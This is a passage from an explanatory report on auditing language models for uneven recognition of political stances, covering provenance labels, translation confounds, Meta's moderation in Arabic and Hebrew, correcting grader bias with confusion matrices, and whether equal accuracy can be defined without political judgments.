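These results cover only one battle, and the exact percentages depend on how Gemini applied its instructions. The instructions described the Romanian account as a "heroic defense" and the Hungarian one as a "treacherous trap", so Gemini may have labelled a source neutral if it favoured Hungary in some other way. Human annotators agreed well with Gemini's labels (Cohen's κ was 0.75 to 0.85), but they used the same categories.

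Only two of the 119 citations appeared in more than one edition. Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because historians in each country write in their own language. Even so, an auditor would have to match the two accounts by event, because they share so few sources.

A publisher's position can also change. Creanga and colleagues scored versions of the Russian Wikipedia article on the Soviet annexation of Bessarabia in 1940, on a scale where higher numbers favour the Romanian account. The score varied between 30 and 65 until it reached 72 in 2024. They suggest that Russian-language editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but have not established the cause. The score also combines the model's label with its confidence in it, so one changed label could produce a large jump. Still, an auditor who labelled every version "pro-Soviet"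 would probably be wrong about the latest one.

Some differences between the sides are omissions, which a stance test can't label because it can only use what an article contains. For example, the Russian Wikipedia hardly mentioned Soviet deportations from Bessarabia until 2024, an omission that favours the Soviet account.

A correct label on a state media article gives the government's position, which may differ from its citizens'. A model might recognise RT's articles reliably and still misread posts by ordinary Russians, who may oppose the war or support it in different words. State media are also only part of a country's press, and in the United States private outlets dominate. A country's state outlets may also differ from one another in wording. Li and colleagues found that both Russia's and Ukraine's used one vocabulary in English for foreign readers and another at home.

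### Missing archives and articles that models have already seen

For some disputes, WorldStateMedia has little or nothing from one side. It contains about 29,000 English pages from Palestinian state media and 12 from Israeli state media. It has 185,000 English pages from Pakistan, but India is not among the 136 countries it covers, so it can't supply both sides of the Kashmir dispute. Countries whose state media are mainly radio and television have few web pages to collect.

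Coverage is also becoming less balanced. Controlled outlets' share of the English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the share has risen sharply since 2024 because publishers blocked web crawlers, which cut the number of independent pages several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. In a dispute between a country with an independent public broadcaster and one with a controlled press, the archive could lose most of one side's recent articles.

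Since the articles come from training data, models may also recognise them from memory. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, Messing, a co-author, gave newer models half of a phrase from state-coordinated media, and they completed it substantially more often than the older models did.

Memorised articles could easily skew the results towards one side. WorldStateMedia has 8.26 million English pages from Russia and 160,000 from Ukraine, so a model trained on such data has had far more chance to memorise the Russian texts. An auditor can check for this by also testing the model on articles published after its training data ends. The dataset can't provide these for current models, because its English part stops in mid-2025 and the rest in mid-2024. If a gap between the two sides appears on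 old articles but not on new ones, memorisation is a likely cause. If it appears on both, the model may have learned one side's way of writing better, which is the kind of unevenness the test is meant to find.

### Using archives without provenance labels

An archive can supply the topics for a test while people supply the labels. For *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) collected 13,374 articles from American coverage of China and Chinese coverage of the United States. They grouped the articles by subject and chose 30 issues about each country, including the treatment of Uyghurs in China and the US approach to gun violence. Because the issues about each country came from the other country's press, both presses had an equal chance to raise uncomfortable subjects.

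This benchmark does not use the articles' own stances. Lim and Röttger combined the 60 issues with 100 writing requests, three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts, and had four models respond to them. Annotators labelled the stance of 500 responses, and Lim and Röttger used these labels to choose a grader for the rest. The design avoids the errors of provenance labels, but it measures what models write about the two countries rather than what they recognise. To test recognition, an auditor could have readers label a sample of the original articles on the same 60 issues.

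*Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* takes this more laborious approach within one country to build its dataset, K-News-Stance. The researchers collected 2,989 Korean articles from 31 outlets on 47 issues. Two trained annotators sorted the articles by genre and labelled the stance of only the analysis and opinion pieces. Labelling by provenance would also assign a side to every straight news report. The final dataset has 2,000 articles. When an article's stance was unclear, the annotators could read others on the same issue. They also labelled 21,650 headlines, opening and closing paragraphs and quotations, whose stance often differs from that of the whole article. For example, one article supports a ban on dog meat but ends with a neutral paragraph about opponents' plans to protest. Agreement between the annotators (Krippendorff's α) ranged from 0.68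 to 0.84.

The study also offers some support for using provenance labels to describe outlets. A model labelled articles from six major Korean outlets on two issues connected to the 2025 presidential election, and the outlets' mix of stances matched their known political leanings. But an outlet can publish many articles that depart from its usual stance, and a test that labelled each article by its outlet would count a model's correct answers on those articles as mistakes.

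Labelling each article made it possible to see that models find supportive articles hardest to recognise. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly identified only 147 of 323, calling 128 neutral and 48 oppositional. Newer models still find them harder than oppositional ones, as the F1 scores from Lee, Han and Park (2026), in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, show:

| Model, reading text only | F1, supportive | F1, neutral | F1, oppositional |
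|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.1 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.3 | 56.3 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9 | 45.1 | 77.6 |

Progressives may support one policy and oppose the next, so the K-News-Stance researchers decided issue by issue whether each stance was progressive, moderate or conservative. They did this for a separate experiment on news recommendations, but an auditor could use the same mapping to calculate a recall gap between progressive and conservative articles. The test would also need a crossed design, with supportive and opposing articles from each side, because the models are worse at recognising supportive articles.

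### Separating side from language

In disputes between countries, each side mostly writes in its own language. If a model recognises Russia's articles in Russian better than Ukraine's articles in Ukrainian, it may simply be better at Russian. To separate the two, the auditor can translate each side's articles into the other's language and test all four combinations. Suppose recall comes out as follows:

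| | In Ukrainian | In Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's articles | 80% (original) | 85% (translated) | 82.5% |
| Russia's articles | 73% (translated) | 84% (original) | 78.5% |
| Average | 76.5% | 84.5% | 80.5% |

On average, the model recognises Ukraine's side better than Russia's by 4 points when the language is the same, and it is 8 points better in Russian than in Ukrainian. On the originals alone, it seems to recognise Russia's side better, by 84% to 80%.

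Translation lowers recall by 3 points in this example. The loss cancels out when the auditor compares the sides, because each has one translated cell. It doesn't cancel if translation does more damage in one direction. With u for the points lost on Ukraine's articles and r for the points lost on Russia's,

measured gap = true gap − (u − r) / 2

If translation cost Ukraine's articles 9 points and Russia's only 1, the true 4-point gap would disappear.

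Translating articles could plausibly lower a model's accuracy by a few points. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash translate K-News-Stance articles into four languages and kept the original labels. Text-only accuracy was 71.2% on the Korean articles, 70.0% in Chinese, 69.7% in English, 68.0% in Indonesian and 67.3% in Arabic. With 907 test articles, chance could explain the smaller drops. Lee and colleagues suggest that translation loses some of the implicit cues to a stance, but the model may also read Arabic less well than Korean. All the articles were originally in Korean, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Testing articles translated from Arabic into Korean would help.

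A translator can also change a stance by choosing a loaded word. If it renders a Russian article's "rejoined" as "was annexed", the text no longer supports Russia's claim, and the model will be marked wrong for reading it correctly. To catch such errors, bilingual readers should label a sample of translations from each side without seeing the originals. The auditor also needs to use the same translation system for both sides. One study of model opinions translated most of its prompts with Microsoft's Azure service but had to use Google Translate for Ukrainian because of a technical problem. In a recognition test, the effect of such a switch could be mistaken for a difference in how well the model recognises each side.

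Translating everything into English is simpler, because both sides' articles then go through one translation. Li and colleagues' pipeline similarly produced English statements from the Russian and Ukrainian articles. But a test in English can't show whether the model reads both sides equally well in the languages their supporters use.

### Opinions that change with the language of the prompt

The language of a prompt can also change which side a model supports, though this is a finding about opinion rather than recognition. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, they asked in both languages. Seven of the models could answer the translated questions, and their positions reversed in 18 of the 49 combinations of model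 and dispute (36.7%). GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues report that models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses, and they suggest that each language's training texts favour the local position.

Waight and colleagues similarly found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. In the US–China benchmark, the share of DeepSeek-V3's responses that were entirely positive about a China-related issue rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. But some of this increase may be a general effect of the language, since GPT-4o mini's share of entirely positive responses about US-related issues also rose, from 10.2% in English to 18.5% in Chinese.

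These experiments don't show whether the language of the instructions also affects recognition. To find out, an auditor could give the model the same article with instructions in each language and check whether the label changes. A test that uses Greek instructions for Greek articles and Turkish instructions for Turkish ones couldn't separate the effect of the instructions' language from the effect of the article's language.

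### Moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

Moderation tools that work unevenly across two languages have already affected people in a conflict. During the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed many posts. According to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025), the company's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including automated moderation, had been biased. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022). The review drew on interviews and on moderation cases in both languages.

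BSR found that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, BSR said the shortfall in Hebrew was "largely due to the lack of a Hebrew classifier". Meta did have a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic. The Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* reports that BSR found no intentional bias but several cases of unintentional bias. In one, a contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, because an armed group has a similar name.

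Deciding whether a post breaks the rules differs from recognising its stance, but the case shows why an audit has to cover the whole system. Suppose 2% of 100,000 Arabic posts break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. Its accuracy is about 97%, but it flags 2,940 legitimate Arabic posts. Hebrew posts have no classifier, so none are flagged automatically, rightly or wrongly. A test of the Arabic classifier alone would miss this difference.

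Wrong removals also left users with "false" strikes that reduced the visibility of their posts, The Intercept (2022) reports from BSR's review. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to implement 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, was assessing six, and declined one.

BSR also found that Meta might not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. A test built from news archives would probably miss this problem, because Arabic news outlets mostly write in the formal standard language. A model could recognise Arabic and Hebrew news articles equally well and still misread posts in Palestinian dialect. The auditor would therefore need to add posts by ordinary users from both sides.

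## What happens when an uneven recogniser grades other models for bias?

Many tests of political bias rely on a grader to label which side each of a model's responses takes. A grader that recognises one side better than the other can make a balanced model appear to lean.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 500 for side A and 500 for side B. The grader recognises 95% of the A responses and 80% of the B responses, and labels the rest neutral. It therefore reports 47.5% for A and 40% for B, a false lean of 7.5 points towards A.

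The false lean also depends on how often the tested model takes a side. With this grader, a model that is neutral in 80% of its responses and splits the rest evenly would show a lean of only 1.5 points. The model that takes sides more often would therefore rank as more biased, even though both models favour the two sides equally often.

### Correcting the counts

If the grader's only mistake is to call some partisan responses neutral, an auditor can correct the result by dividing by recall:

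True share of A = reported share of A / recall on A

This gives 47.5 / 0.95 = 50% for A and 40 / 0.80 = 50% for B.

Most graders also make other mistakes, so the general correction uses the full confusion matrix. Write M(j, k) for the share of responses with true label k that the grader labels j. Then

Reported share of j = Σ M(j, k) × true share of k

summed over the true labels k. In matrix form, this is q = Mp, where q holds the reported shares and p the true ones, so the correction is p = M⁻¹q. For example, suppose the grader behaves as follows:

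| Grader's label | Truly A | Truly neutral | Truly B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 6% |
| Neutral | 4% | 85% | 14% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 80% |

If the true shares are 40% A, 20% neutral and 40% B, the grader reports 42.4%, 24.2% and 33.4%, a false lean of 9 points towards A. Dividing by recall alone still leaves a lean of about 3 points, because it does not correct for the neutral and B responses that the grader labelled A. Solving the three equations together recovers the true shares.

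The correction is only as precise as the estimates of the grader's errors. If the auditor in the first example had measured recall on 100 texts per side, the corrected lean would be 0 with a 95% interval of about ±5.4 points, however many responses the model wrote. With 500 texts per side, the interval would be about ±2.4 points.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on the tested model's responses as on the validation texts used to measure those errors. Suppose an auditor uses social media posts and measures recall of 95% on A and 80% on B. The tested model writes more explicitly than the people who wrote the posts, so the grader's recall on its B responses is 92%, while recall on A stays at 95%. If the true shares are again 40% A, 20% neutral and 40% B, and the grader labels all the neutral responses correctly, it reports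 38% for A and 36.8% for B. Dividing by the recall measured on the posts gives 40% for A and 46% for B, which turns a false lean of 1.2 points towards A into one of 6 points towards B.

Validation texts should therefore come from the tested model itself, in response to the same kind of prompt as the test uses. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared fixed templates, such as "Write an essay about X", with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to resemble real users' requests. Three graders agreed less about the responses to the realistic prompts (Krippendorff's α was 0.82, against 0.91 for the templates), probably because those responses were more hedged. Error rates measured on responses to templates could underestimate the error rates on responses to realistic prompts.

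An auditor who tells the tested model which side to write for still needs human labels, because the model may not follow that instruction well enough for it to serve as the gold label. In an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro recognised far more of Claude's left-leaning summaries than its right-leaning ones. Claude may have made the right-leaning summaries less recognisable, or Gemini may have been worse at recognising them.

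### One grader for 25 million responses

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 212 political issues with templates taken from real requests for writing help, a design that Lim and Röttger's US–China benchmark adapts. Eight models from 2024 or earlier produced roughly 25 million responses. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight, labelled them all on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

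To choose the grader, two researchers labelled 500 model responses, disagreeing on only 14, and compared the labels with those from 13 models, each tested with eight prompts. Llama scored a macro-F1 of 0.77, or 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label, and it almost never confused "pro" with "con". The grading prompt, as printed, contains a mistake. It describes a typical "mostly con" response as a core example of "2", which is the label for "mostly pro". If this mistake had led Llama to label many "con" responses as "pro", the comparison with human labels should have revealed it.

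This is a fairly thorough check, but a macro-F1 doesn't compare recall on the left and right. The sample is also small even for comparing "pro" with "con". It has 200 "pro" and 147 "con" responses, so with recall near 90%, the margin of error on the difference in recall would be about ±6 points.

Errors of that size wouldn't overturn the main political result. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' stances on 20 issues with data on US voters were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters' stances and 0.8 away from Republican voters'. A grader that rarely confuses "pro" with "con" is very unlikely to have created such a large difference.

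Other results are more sensitive to the grader. GPT-4o mini usually hedged on 77 issues when asked to write positively and on 86 when asked to write negatively. Most of the grader's errors confused "only" with "mostly", and such errors could easily explain this small difference. Röttger and colleagues also found the eight models strikingly similar. If a grader makes the same errors on every model, those errors can only make the models' stances look more alike, so the true differences may be somewhat larger.

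### Discarding the uncertain responses

*Only a Little to the Left* trained a grader to label whether responses agreed or disagreed with political statements, using 1,320 labelled responses for training and another 264 for testing. To improve accuracy, the researchers kept only labels with a grader confidence of at least 0.9. This raised the grader's macro-F1 to 0.93 but removed about a third of the full dataset.

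On the remaining test responses, the grader's recall was 89% for "agree" and 97% for "disagree". With only 55 and 39 responses, chance could explain the difference. The study's measure of bias also gives some protection against uneven recall. It compares a model's net agreement with right-wing statements to its net agreement with left-wing ones, so a balanced model still scores zero if the grader misses agreement equally often for both. But the error wouldn't cancel if the grader were worse at recognising agreement with right-wing statements than with left-wing ones, which can't be checked from recall figures split only into "agree" and "disagree".

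Discarding responses with uncertain labels can make the results lean towards one side even if every remaining label is correct, because the grader's labels may be uncertain more often for one side's responses. A test that does this should use a sample that people have labelled to report how many responses it discarded from each side.

### Three graders and a majority vote

Chalkidis used three graders from places with different regulations: DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the EU and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from the US. The graders labelled responses by GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, so none of them graded a model from its own developer. The final label was the one most graders chose.

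A majority vote helps most when the graders make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders has 95% recall on A and 80% on B, and calls the rest neutral. If their errors are independent, the majority has 99.3% recall on A and 89.6% on B, which reduces the gap from 15 points to about 10. If all three miss the same responses, the gap stays at 15.

Agreement was lowest on the war between Russia and Ukraine, with an α of 0.60 for templated prompts and 0.72 for realistic ones. DeepSeek differed from the other two graders more than they differed from each other. If the graders vote, the American and European ones will usually outvote DeepSeek, but that doesn't show that they are right. Chalkidis checked the graders only against one another, not against human labels, and acknowledges that models developed under different regulations don't necessarily have different political leanings.

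Uneven grading affects some results more than others. When GPT-5.4 mini answered neutral requests for its opinion on the war, its average lean towards Ukraine was 1.16 with templated prompts and 0.26 with realistic ones, on a scale from −2 to 2. A constant lean in the graders' labels would shift both averages, but it would largely cancel out of the comparison between them because the same graders labelled both sets of responses.

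High agreement between graders can't rule out such a lean. Two graders might each have 95% recall on A and 80% on B, and grade an even mix of A and B responses. They would agree on about 79% of responses if their errors were independent and on all of them if their errors were identical, but the false lean would be 7.5 points for each grader in both cases. Models trained on similar web pages could plausibly share many errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they treat both sides equally.

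### Anthropic's paired prompts

Some graders compare two responses for balance instead of labelling the stance of each. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political perspectives. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

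| Tested model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These scores don't show which side the models favoured. If Sonnet 4.5 fell short on 6% of pairs, or about 81, it may have written better for the left in all of them, or for the left in half and the right in the other half. The test's measure of how often responses acknowledge opposing views has the same limitation. A model that added caveats to every right-leaning essay and no left-leaning one would score 50%, as would a model that added them to half of each. The even-handedness score might reflect the difference, but only if the grader detects it.

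Anthropic also had other models regrade some of the responses, which was sensible because Sonnet 4.5 was grading itself and its competitors. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while people in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time. But most pairs passed, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them.

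The two graders' even-handedness scores for the tested models correlated at 0.86, so the graders ranked the models similarly. The correlation could be just as high if both graders overlooked the same weaknesses in essays for one side.

GPT-5's regrading covered 250 prompts, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 and Claude differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which, for one response, the model only said that the issue was complex and disputed, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave these pairs a failing grade, which fits the test's stated criteria better.

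Some of the disagreement may also come from different cut-offs. Claude's grades used the probabilities it gave to possible answers, while GPT-5 gave only a final answer, so Anthropic couldn't match the two cut-offs exactly. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader defines even-handedness. The regrading doesn't show whether either grader was more lenient when the weaker response was for the right than when it was for the left.

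Newer Claude models have scored higher. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or a confidence interval for the October result. If the grader also changed, that could explain some of the improvement.

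The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own test of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, using a grader from another developer. The two models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. The Wilson interval for 34 out of 36 runs from 82% to 98%, so a test this small couldn't distinguish a model that scores 90% from one that scores 97%, even if it had used Anthropic's method.

### What a bias test should publish

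Researchers who use a grader to label stances should publish its full confusion matrix for each political side, measured on responses from the tested models. Readers from both camps should supply the gold labels without seeing the grader's answers. Detecting a 5-point recall gap takes about 560 responses per side if recall is near 90%. Researchers should also break the matrix down by tested model and by topic where the sample allows, since a grader may be even on taxation and uneven on a war. Others can then correct the scores and calculate how much of a reported lean could come from the grader.

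A grader that compares pairs needs a different check. The auditor can start with pairs of left-wing and right-wing essays that readers from both camps consider equally good, then weaken one essay in each pair by removing its best evidence. The weakened essay should be the left-wing one in a random half of the pairs and the right-wing one in the rest. If the grader detects 90% of the weakened left-wing essays but only 70% of the weakened right-wing ones, it will pass too many models that write badly for the right. The auditor should also present each pair in both orders, because graders can favour a response for where it appears in the pair.

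## Can equal accuracy be defined without political judgments?

Critics of political bias tests often object that the test itself takes a side. This objection is easy to make against tests of what a model writes, because somebody has to decide what a fair essay on abortion looks like. It is harder to make against a recall gap, because the auditor only has to count the model's mistakes in identifying which side a text takes.

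### The case for a neutral measure

Recognising a stance requires no opinion about who is right. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a post demanding a ban is against legal abortion. In the study of global-warming statements, crowd workers' political party made little difference to their labels.

The measure can also treat both sides identically. For example, an auditor might require that

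|recall on A − recall on B| < 5 points

Swapping the names A and B leaves this rule unchanged, so it can't favour a side by name. People could accept it before knowing which side they were on. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar test for principles of justice, the "veil of ignorance". In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this test to defend their own symmetric definition. They call an AI response neutral if it gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two levels equal.

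Some common arguments against neutrality are also much weaker when applied to equal accuracy. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. They say there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political too, and that declining to take a position helps whichever side is already stronger. They also say nobody can fully check for neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But a model doesn't need a neutral point between left and right to recognise that a left-wing post is left-wing, and an auditor can count the model's errors without knowing what its developer intended.

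The argument works well for clear texts, but less well when readers know what will happen to the author. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say that someone had broken the code than that the relevant features were present. Annotators who know a platform will remove posts "supporting" an armed group might likewise use that label more cautiously than annotators who think they are only describing posts. If they sympathise more with one side's authors, they may be more cautious with that side's posts.

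### Choices before scoring

Someone has to decide what A and B are before a rule can treat them alike. The auditor makes at least seven decisions before scoring any text.

| Decision | Example | Possible effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which disputes count | Carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing | The test misses errors on texts by climate sceptics |
| How many sides there are | "Legal in all cases" and "legal in most cases" form one side | High recall on absolutists hides low recall on moderates |
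| What the sides are called | "Pro-life" or "anti-abortion" | The model may recognise a side better under one name |
| Which positions are left or right | Support for tariffs | The same errors count against a different side |
| Where neutral begins | Sharing one side's news without comment | The correct answers change, perhaps mostly for one side |
| Which texts represent a side | Politicians' speeches or anonymous posts | One side's sample may be more explicit |
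| How much each issue counts | Equally, or by number of posts | One large issue can outweigh several small ones |

The choice of disputes depends partly on what people regard as settled. Stray and colleagues selected 20 questions about values and policy and excluded questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring. That makes sense when judging what a model writes, because a balanced answer could present an established fact as one of two opinions. But an auditor has good reason to include such disputes in a recognition test, because a model can correctly identify a text as sceptical about climate change without implying that the sceptic is right.

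Fisher and colleagues also had to decide which questions were settled. In a small evaluation of chatbots, they chose direct answers as the desired response to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and presenting several viewpoints as a desired response to statements from the Political Compass questionnaire. They call these choices subjective. Many people would agree with these choices, but a government that rejects some of those rights would not.

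Naming the sides is difficult because each prefers its own name. Daffara and colleagues list "pro-life" among the one-sided terms that reveal a writer's ideology, but many people who hold that view dislike the alternative, "anti-abortion". Stray and colleagues avoid both terms by asking "Should abortion be legal?" and calling the sides "for" and "against", but other decisions remain. Their "for" side combines people who want abortion to be legal in all cases with those who want it legal in most. Someone who would ban it after 15 weeks might choose either side, depending on how they interpret "most cases".

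The neutral label brings back part of the problem that Fisher and colleagues describe. Daffara and colleagues note that sorting texts into biased and unbiased arguably assumes that neutral, factual texts exist. Stance recognition assumes less, because a text can take no position on one target and still be slanted in other ways. But the auditor still has to decide, without a formula, how much evidence is enough to say that a text takes a position.

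### One dataset, two opposite gaps

These decisions can change which side a model seems to recognise better. Imagine a test with 800 posts about abortion and tariffs. The test has a crossed design, so a tendency to answer "for" or "against" has no effect. Readers from both camps agree on the stance of every post.

| Position | Posts | Correctly recognised | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| For legal abortion | 300 | 264 | 88% |
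| Against legal abortion | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Against tariffs | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| For tariffs | 100 | 70 | 70% |

To calculate a gap between left and right, the auditor has to count support for tariffs as either left-leaning or right-leaning. Counting it as right-leaning fits the Republican Party under Donald Trump, but many trade unions and left-wing politicians have long wanted to protect jobs from foreign competition, which fits counting it as left-leaning. The auditor can also give equal weight to each post or to each issue. The table shows recall on the left minus recall on the right for each combination of these choices.

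| | Posts weighted equally | Issues weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff supporters count as right | +11 points | +14 points |
| Tariff supporters count as left | +1 point | −6 points |

Two auditors could use the same posts, gold labels and model answers, yet one could report that the model recognises the left better by 11 points and the other that it recognises the right better by 6. Agreeing on what each text says therefore isn't enough to settle which side the model recognises better.

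The figures for each issue don't depend on either choice. The model recognises supporters of legal abortion 8 points better than opponents, and opponents of tariffs 20 points better than supporters. In this example, the auditor makes most of the political judgments when combining the issues into "left" and "right". Defining equal accuracy on tariffs takes relatively few political judgments, but defining it for the left and the right requires a theory of what they are.

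Real results can depend on the issue in the same way. Stray and colleagues found that Grok's default responses got more approval from the liberal side on some issues and from the conservative side on others. In Ng and colleagues' comparison, the favoured side changed with the dataset, perhaps partly because they counted views on atheism for one side only.

### Contested, or a matter of degree?

A measurement isn't political just because it requires choices. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that even measuring height requires decisions about shoes, hair and posture. Those decisions are usually harmless, but a kitchen counter designed around standing height may be unusable for someone in a wheelchair.

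Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, the idea someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. They call fairness an essentially contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. They argue that many debates about fairness formulas are really debates about values, and that conducting them in mathematics excludes the people most affected. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly criticises researchers for concentrating on how to measure unfairness before defining what it means in the context at hand.

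In the tariff example, if both auditors want to know how often the model misreads a randomly chosen post, weighting posts equally is the right method, and anyone who weights issues equally has made a technical mistake. But if one of them wants to know whether the model treats people evenly on every issue, the two are measuring different things, and more statistics won't resolve their disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of a contested idea they are using, so that others can dispute it. They don't conclude that such ideas are impossible to measure.

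Fisher and colleagues also think that measurement is worthwhile, despite their paper's title. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. In one of them, uniform neutrality, a system M gives similar answers to the same input x when only background details change from K to L:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

The details could include a user's location. A cue-swap test checks for something similar by changing the name attached to a text. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a system can pass such a test and still be biased, because its answers can all be slanted the same way.

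They also propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a system's leanings without reducing them to one score. It could separate economic issues from social ones, and supporters of the establishment from its opponents. The second distinction could matter a great deal for a stance recogniser, because if a model misread anti-establishment posts from the left and the right equally often, the left–right gap would be zero and would not reveal the problem. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the label, and that decision also requires political judgment.

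In a test of recognition, a conclusion depends less on political judgments if it stays the same when people with different politics make the choices. This is a workable answer to the objection that degrees of neutrality make no sense without a fixed idea of perfect neutrality. The 20-point gap on tariffs holds under both ways of grouping the positions, but the 11-point gap in favour of the left holds under only one.

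### Should harder language count against the model?

Auditors who agree on the sides can still disagree about whether to compare them on equally difficult posts. The model described earlier reads sarcasm equally badly from everyone, but it misreads side B more often because B's posts are more often sarcastic. Its accuracy gap is zero on equally hard posts and 12 points on the posts people actually write.

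The case for equalising difficulty is that the model treats similar texts alike. Sarcasm, not B's views, causes the extra errors, and the model would misread A's supporters just as often if they were equally sarcastic. But B's supporters can reply that sarcasm is how they talk, that nobody has shown it to be a worse way of talking, and that the model misreads them more often whatever the reason.

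Jacobs and Wallach describe a comparable conflict between individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, and group fairness, which requires treating different groups similarly. They add that similarity is contested. How difficult a text is can also be contested, because a text that confuses outsiders may be obvious to the community it comes from.

Their healthcare example shows how adjusting for the wrong thing can hide a problem. Several models used patients' expected costs to identify who most needed extra care. Because access to care was unequal, Black and white patients with similar needs had incurred very different costs. The models therefore rated patients with the same predicted costs as equally needy, although their health was not comparable. Similarly, if outsiders rate B's coded posts as hard, the rating partly measures how unfamiliar outsiders are with B.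 Adjusting for it would excuse errors the model makes because of the same unfamiliarity.

The choice between the raw and adjusted gap depends on what the auditor wants to find out. The adjusted gap helps a developer work out why the model fails. The raw gap is the better guide for deciding whether to use the model, because a pollster or platform will apply the model to real posts. If an auditor adjusts for difficulty, readers from B's community should help rate that difficulty.

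### When mistakes cost one side more

Equal error rates are a less obvious goal when errors have unequal consequences. A platform that mistakes condemnation of an armed group for praise might suspend someone in a war zone who uses the account to reach relatives. The same mistake might only annoy a supporter of the other side who lives in safety. If harm is what matters, the requirement becomes

error rate on A × cost of an error to A = error rate on B × cost of an error to B

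With a 10% error rate on A, and errors that cost B five times as much, B's error rate would have to be 2%.

Each side will say its own losses are worse, and there is no agreed unit for comparing a lost audience with a lost contact. Requiring equal error rates avoids that argument, but only by treating the two losses as equal, which is also a judgment. Treating them as equal seems a sensible default, provided that the auditor departs from it when there is good evidence about the losses, such as records of how long each side's users lost their accounts.

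Equal recall and equal precision usually conflict, and the choice between them also depends on who the errors affect. Jacobs and Wallach explain that in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, balanced error rates make the errors each group experiences comparable, while equal precision makes a score mean the same thing for both groups. With stance labels, someone whose post the model might misread cares about recall, while a journalist who quotes posts labelled "pro-B" cares more about precision.

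Equality can also be a bad goal by itself, because a developer can achieve it by making the model worse. Consider three recognisers:

| Recogniser | Recall on A | Recall on B | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| Q | 83% | 86% | 3 points |
| R | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

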